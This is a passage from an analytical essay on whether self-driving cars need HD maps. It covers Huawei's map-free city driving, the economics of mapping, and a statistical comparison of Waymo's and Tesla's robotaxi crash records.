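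TMTPost (2023) gives similar reasons for the industry as a whole, with cost first, followed by improvements in live detection and the small number of companies that hold the top level of licence for making HD maps. A carmaker without that licence has to buy its maps from a company that has one, or work through it, and then depends on that company for every update. The licences may also explain why Chinese carmakers didn't copy Mobileye. Storing a map built from customers' cars would probably raise the same legal problem, because it is still a map, while a car that works out the lanes as it drives and doesn't store them raises less of one.

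Huawei launched the new system in April 2023. It could drive in cities with or without an HD map, according to 42HOW's *Huawei Unveils Advanced Driving System 2.0 and More* (2023). Pandaily's *Huawei Releases Second-generation Autonomous Driving System without Relying on High-precision Maps* describes a neural network that infers the layout of the road and recognises traffic lights without an HD map. This is the kind of online mapping that the benchmarks test, used on a commercial scale. The car still needs a navigation map for its route, so "map-free" in Huawei's advertising refers only to HD maps.

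Huawei dropped HD maps but kept lidar, along with radar and cameras. Neither Waymo nor Tesla uses lidar without an HD map. Huawei's reasons for dropping the maps were all about making and updating them, so they didn't apply to lidar.

By the launch, city driving had reached Shenzhen, Shanghai and Guangzhou. On 1 February 2024, Aito released an update that made it available in all 338 cities of mainland China, according to CarNewsChina's *Huawei Aito launched the first batch of “Map free NCA”* (2024). No survey fleet is known to have mapped cities that quickly. XPeng, an electric carmaker in Guangzhou, took a similar path. It introduced city driving there in 2022 with HD maps, and in 2023 began extending it to cities without them.

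A system can be available in a city without driving well there, and the only performance figure Huawei gave with the launch was for motorways. Drivers had to take over once every 200 kilometres on average, compared with once every 100 in the older version. The new rate is about once every two hours, which is useful for a supervised car but far too often for a driverless one. The figure also doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the map, because Huawei changed much else at the same time.

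By November 2025, 30 models had Huawei's system, and the company was aiming for more than 80 by the end of 2026, according to AutoTechInsight's *Huawei expands Qiankun ADS to 80 vehicle models*. Huawei also plans to go beyond supervised driving, according to AutoTechInsight's *Huawei outlines Level 3-to-Level 4 autonomy rollout with 2026 low-speed pilots*. It plans low-speed city trials in 2026 at Level 4, where no person has to be ready to take over, followed by large-scale sales in 2027 at Level 3, where the driver may look away but must take over when asked.

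### Baidu and the driverless taxis

The Chinese companies that run driverless taxis don't appear to have followed the carmakers in using fewer maps. Baidu, the search company, built its taxi service on its own HD maps and holds one of the scarce licences. Baidu also makes Apollo, the open-source driving package that Bot Auto's team used for comparison. Apollo locates the car by matching laser brightness to a stored map, much as Stanford's system did.

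That is indirect evidence about the taxis, because they run newer software than the public package. Baidu doesn't appear to have announced that its taxis no longer use HD maps, or to have published how heavily they still depend on them. The same is true of its rivals Pony.ai and WeRide. Like Waymo, Baidu may now treat the map as one input among several.

### Business or belief?

In an interview published by UKi Media & Events, Shashua said that mapping a city the conventional way, with a lidar car and manual work, costs about $10 million. He sells the alternative, so the figure may be high, but it shows how much the burden of mapping costs depends on the type of business. At that price, mapping 338 Chinese cities would cost about $3.4 billion. Spread over 3 million cars, the sales target in AutoTechInsight's headline, that is more than $1,100 a car, before any updates. Waymo gives about 17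 million rides a year in the San Francisco Bay Area, so a $10 million map would cost it about 60 cents a ride in the first year and only upkeep after that.

Mobileye makes the same distinction in its annual report, between taxi fleets in a limited area and private cars that must drive anywhere. On this evidence, whether a company can afford to survey roads with its own lidar cars depends largely on its type of business. Taxi operators can, but companies that sell cars for use across a whole country mostly can't.

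Brook-Jones (2023), in *Volvo EX90 to support Google's new HD map*, reports that Volvo planned to use Google's HD map in a car for private buyers. A map supplier can split the cost between many carmakers. Volvo wanted the map first for supervised features such as changing lanes, which could switch off where the map ended.

Mobileye and Tesla both put cameras in millions of private cars that have to work anywhere, but for years they disagreed about whether a car should store lanes at all, so the type of business doesn't settle the question. In 2021 Mobileye's Shashua thought it unrealistic for a car's software to understand lanes, signals and rights of way on the spot as reliably as it could detect other road users. He also said that a good map made performance about ten times better, according to Quartz's *The last major obstacle to cracking the code on self-driving cars*. Tesla's Musk had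 told investors in 2019 that such maps were a mistake. The two companies' cars, customers and sensors were much alike, so they disagreed mostly about what live detection could do.

Huawei's change supports the same conclusion. Its customers were private owners before and after 2023, and HD maps had always been expensive. Better neural networks had improved live detection enough to sell a city-driving system without the maps, which let Chinese carmakers avoid that cost.

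Each company's view of maps also fits its commercial interests. Mobileye's annual report mentions plans to earn money from its maps, and every carmaker that joins improves a product that rivals can't easily copy. Huawei and XPeng would have had to pay for maps, while Baidu already owned its own. Shashua's tenfold figure may be right, but he gave it as the head of a company that makes maps, and Mobileye hasn't published a test of the same car with and without a map. Tesla's decision in October 2026 to build its own maps is more telling, because it contradicted what the company had said for seven years.

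## What the two driverless fleets show

By the autumn of 2026, Waymo and Tesla were both carrying passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel. Only Waymo's cars used HD maps, so their crash records are closer to a road test of the two designs than any laboratory score is. But Tesla's record is far smaller than Waymo's.

| | Waymo | Tesla robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million by the end of June 2026 | Nearly 2 million by the end of September 2026 |
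| Cars | Nearly 3,900 | About 1,000 |
| Cities | 14 | At least three (Austin, Dallas and Houston) |
| Sensors | Cameras, lidar and radar | Cameras |

Waymo publishes its mileage on a safety page. Tesla reported its mileage with its third-quarter results, according to 苏. The number of Tesla cars is NHTSA's estimate in its *ODI Resume* (2026), and the number of Waymo cars is the number covered by its July recall. By early 2026, Waymo was driving more than 4 million miles a week, twice Tesla's entire driverless total.

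### Which crashes reach the regulator

Both fleets' crash counts come from reports required by NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. If a driverless system was on within 30 seconds of a crash, the company must report it when someone died or went to hospital, a car hit a pedestrian or cyclist, an airbag fired, a car needed towing, or property damage exceeded a threshold. For supervised systems, such as the software Tesla sells to its customers, property damage or a tow alone doesn't require a report. The same collision with a dumpster could therefore be reported for a driverless Tesla but not for a customer's.

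NHTSA doesn't require companies to report mileage, so calculating a crash rate means dividing NHTSA's crash counts by whatever mileage the companies choose to publish. Companies can also ask NHTSA to withhold their crash descriptions, as Tesla did for a long time. When Tesla's descriptions came out, they showed that remote operators had been driving in at least two of the robotaxi crashes, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. In July 2025, one operator took over at the request of the employee in the car, sped up, and drove over a kerb into a metal fence.

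### Waymo against human drivers

Waymo compares its cars' crashes with those of human drivers in the same places. It takes its own crashes from the federal reports and counts them regardless of fault. The human crashes come from police records for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates. The comparison leaves out freeways because Waymo's cars haven't driven enough miles on them yet.

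The fair way to compare Waymo with human drivers is by crashed vehicles per mile rather than crashes per mile, because every crash in Waymo's record involves one of its own cars. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. Nationally, police reports for 2022 give 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

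Waymo also gives more weight to human crash rates in the districts where its cars drive most, since dense areas have more crashes. It raises the human injury crash rate by nearly half because about 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag crashes or serious injuries, although some of those probably go unreported too.

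The counts below follow from the differences and percentages that Waymo gives.

| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag fired in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |

Human crash rates vary far more between cities than Waymo's do.

| Area | Waymo's driverless miles | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Injury crashes per million miles, human drivers |
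|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 |

Several objections to these numbers are reasonable. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Sober, attentive drivers would be a harder standard, but nobody records how many miles they drive. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day either, because nobody records how many miles people drive at each hour. Its cars are also newer than most, but an insurance study of 25 million Waymo miles compared them with cars from model years 2018 to 2021 and still found 86 per cent fewer property damage claims and 90 per cent fewer injury claims. Some Waymo cars are empty, which leaves fewer people to hurt, but that can't explain much, since airbag crashes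 fell by the same 82 per cent.

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the federal crash descriptions one by one and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. By that standard, Waymo's driverless cars had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often and were rear-ended 40 per cent less often. The researchers relied on Waymo for its mileage, and they think reading descriptions by hand can't continue as the fleets grow. The 68 per cent figure may understate the difference, because real people often don't report crashes that a reasonable person would.

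### Tesla's three kinds of mile

Tesla's figures cover three kinds of driving, and it makes no sense to add them together.

| Who is watching | Miles | Crashes | What counts as a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer in the driver's seat | 4.4 billion | 830 | An airbag or similar device fired |
| A Tesla employee in the robotaxi | About 800,000 by mid-January 2026 | 14 | Anything reportable to NHTSA |
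| Nobody in the car | Nearly 2 million by the end of September 2026 | 24 | Anything reportable to NHTSA |

The first row, from Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*, works out to one major collision per 5.3 million miles. According to Electrek, Tesla compares this with one per 660,000 miles for the average American driver. Tesla counts a collision if its software was on in the five seconds before impact, according to All Global News' *Tesla Safety Report*.

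The American average is a poor match for Tesla's own count. Tesla built the average from a federal sample of crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed a tow, which can happen without any airbag firing. That makes the average driver look worse by comparison. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, adds that the average American car is more than 12 years old, and dismisses Tesla's document as "marketing puffery".

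Tesla rightly considers the comparison with its own manually driven cars the most direct, because the cars and the recording equipment are the same. But drivers choose when to switch the software on, and they step in when it goes wrong. The 830 collisions are those that neither the software nor the driver prevented, so they can't show how often the software would crash without a driver to step in.

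Tesla's European tests have a similar problem. *Article 39*, Tesla's page of evidence for European regulators, reports that its own engineering cars drove 793,000 miles in eight countries without a collision "due to" the software's performance. Waymo's figures, by contrast, include crashes that were other people's fault. Even if Tesla's figure is taken at face value, the rate of such collisions could be as high as one in about 264,000 miles, by the rule of three. Tesla also ran more than 230,000 tests of set situations, such as a particular roundabout or crosswalk, with no safety-critical events and a pass rate above 99 per cent, which could still mean some 2,300 failures.

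Fortune (2026) reported that by early 2026 the robotaxis with an employee on board had been in 14 crashes over an estimated 800,000 miles. It put this at eight times the human rate, assuming that people have one crash per 500,000 miles. That is close to the national rate of crashes, but the comparison should use the rate of crashed vehicles, which is 3.3 per million miles. At that rate, people would have been in about 2.6 crashes over the same distance, so the ratio drops to about five. It would drop further if the human count included minor crashes that nobody reports to the police.

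Tesla began removing the employees on 22 January 2026. In July its head of AI claimed more than 380,000 driverless miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Tesla's driverless cars had already crashed several times by then, so the company evidently didn't consider those crashes notable.

The fullest count of Tesla's driverless crashes is by Brad Munchen, a critic of the company, in his newsletter. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) finds 24 in the federal files, with three a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. Another 19 crashes happened with an employee on board. Munchen argues that crashes have grown faster than miles, but by Tesla's own mileage, the driverless cars' crash rate fell. They had nine crashes over roughly 400,000 miles by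 the end of July, or one per 45,000 miles or so, and 15 over the next 1.6 million miles or so, or about one per 107,000.

Many of the crashes are minor. Tesla's two-seat Cybercab began carrying riders in Austin on 3 September and had eight crashes by mid-November, four in driverless cars and four under human supervision. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes a car hitting a pothole at 5 mph and a car driving across a pavement and off the kerb at 3 mph. The most serious crash appears to have been a supervised car's collision with another car at 53 mph in Florida, for which the report lists the injuries as unknown.

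### How little 2 million miles can show

Crashes are rare events, and the usual way to handle them is the Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of seeing $k$ crashes when the true rate would produce $\mu$ on average:

$$P(k)=\frac{\mu^k e^{-\mu}}{k!}$$

The lower end of the 95 per cent range is the smallest $\mu$ that would give at least the observed number of crashes 2.5 per cent of the time. The upper end is the largest $\mu$ that would give no more than that number 2.5 per cent of the time. Waymo uses this method too. The range for $\mu$ is 0.025 to 5.57 for one crash and 15.4 to 35.7 for 24 crashes. Dividing both ends by the miles driven gives the range for the crash rate.

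| Record | Crashes | Miles | Crashes per million miles | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, any injury | 183 | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 0.58 to 0.78 |
| Waymo, serious injury or death | 3 | 271.3 million | 0.01 | 0.002 to 0.03 |
| Tesla driverless, any injury | 1 | 2 million | 0.5 | 0.01 to 2.8 |
| Tesla driverless, all reported | 24 | 2 million | 12 | 7.7 to 17.9 |
| Tesla with an employee, all reported | 14 | 0.8 million | 17.5 | 9.6 to 29.4 |

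Tesla's driverless cars could have anywhere from a fiftieth of Waymo's injury crash rate to four times that rate. A fleet exactly as safe as Waymo's would average 1.3 injury crashes in 2 million miles, but it would have none about a quarter of the time and three or more about 15 per cent of the time.

A single crash can change how Tesla compares with human drivers. Human drivers in Austin have 3.25 injury crashes per million miles on Waymo's measure, just above the top of Tesla's range, so Tesla looks better than they do when only one injury crash is counted. The one in the table is the driverless crash for which Munchen notes a hospital visit. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* describes a case that fits, in which a robotaxi in Dallas went over a pothole at 29 mph and a rider said they had sought medical care. Loynds also mentions a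 hospital visit after a 5 mph Cybercab crash in Austin. If that was a second driverless case, Tesla's range would reach 3.6 and include the human rate.

Serious-injury crashes are rarer still, at 0.17 per million miles for Austin's human drivers. A fleet as safe as those drivers would have about a 71 per cent chance of driving 2 million miles without one, and a fleet three times as dangerous would have a 36 per cent chance. Tesla says its driverless mileage is growing by more than 10 per cent a week. At that rate, which would be hard to sustain, it would match Waymo's June total in about a year.

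When crashes of all kinds are counted, Tesla's driverless cars probably have more reportable crashes per mile than Waymo's, though these counts can't show how many more. Munchen counts more than 2,700 reports since 2021 from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company. Dividing them by Waymo's 271 million miles gives about ten per million, not far below Tesla's 12. That overstates Waymo's rate, because the reports include Zoox's crashes, crashes with a person at the wheel, crashes after June 2026, and slight contacts from before June 2025, when NHTSA added the damage threshold.

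### Why the difference isn't the map

If Tesla's injury rate settled at twice Waymo's, the missing map would be one of many possible reasons. Waymo's lidar and radar would help in glare or fog on any street, mapped or not. Waymo's remote staff also answer questions while the car keeps driving itself, whereas Tesla's can steer, brake and accelerate. Munchen finds that a remote operator was driving in five Tesla crashes, three of them since January, and in none of the Waymo and Zoox reports.

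Location alone could produce a gap of that size, since human drivers have 3.4 times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Hours and weather also affect crash rates. Tesla's Cybercabs in Austin at first stopped running at 11 pm, and Waymo's five comparison areas get hardly any snow. Each company keeps its cars away from some places it thinks they can't yet handle. Waymo also had years of driverless service in which to find its mistakes, while Tesla's driverless record covers about eight months.

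Even if all of this were equal, total crash rates would be a crude measure of how much a map helps, because most of Waymo's remaining injury crashes have little to do with how well the car knows the road. Nearly half of them, 88 of about 183, are front-to-rear collisions. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* gives an example from Arizona in June 2026 that a map could not have prevented, in which a speeding SUV hit a Waymo car waiting at a red light.

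A map of signs, signals and lanes should help most at junctions, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes against 404 expected from human drivers. But a car that never gets drunk, looks in every direction at once and doesn't run red lights would do well there even without the map, so the reduction is weak evidence that the map helps. If taking the map away doubled those 15 crashes, Waymo's total would rise from 183 to 198, a difference well within what chance alone could produce.

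Waymo's record doesn't allow a comparison of driving with and without the map either, because its cars travel only on roads it mapped in advance, a limit that analysts raised in Quartz (2026). Waymo's published rates also combine all its software releases, so they wouldn't show an effect if newer versions relied on the map less.

### A test that could isolate the map

Running the same cars and software on the same streets with and without the map, as proposed earlier, could isolate the map's effect, especially if the cars switched it on or off at random for each trip. Counting crashes would be impractical. If removing the map raised the injury rate by a fifth, from 0.67 to 0.80 per million miles, reliably detecting the increase would take about 640 million miles with the map and as many without. That would take about six years at 4 million miles a week, and Waymo would have to carry passengers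 in cars it suspected were less safe. Counting how often a supervisor has to step in would take far fewer miles, about 350,000 with the map and as many without, by the earlier estimate.

Simulation would be cheaper. Waymo says it has driven tens of billions of simulated miles, and it could run the same scenes with and without the map. It would have to train a separate version of the software for the runs without the map, because a model trained with a map loses accuracy when the map is removed, as Nissan's D2HDMap did. Lorries would also have to block signs about as often in the simulator as on real streets, or the map would look less useful than it is.

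Neither Waymo's safety page nor its August 2026 account of its maps includes such a comparison. The nearest published evidence is still the research on recorded drives, where HD maps had mixed effects.

Tesla may soon be better placed to run the test than Waymo. Its customers drove about 1.9 billion supervised miles in North America in 2025, according to EVwire, or about 5 million a day. If Tesla gave its new maps to a random half of the cars that receive version 15 of Full Self-Driving, those cars would cover the 700,000 miles in a few hours. Tesla would need many more miles than that because customers take over for many reasons, including impatience, but it would have them within weeks. If it gives the maps to everyone at once, it will be hard to separate their effect from that of the much larger neural network in the same update.
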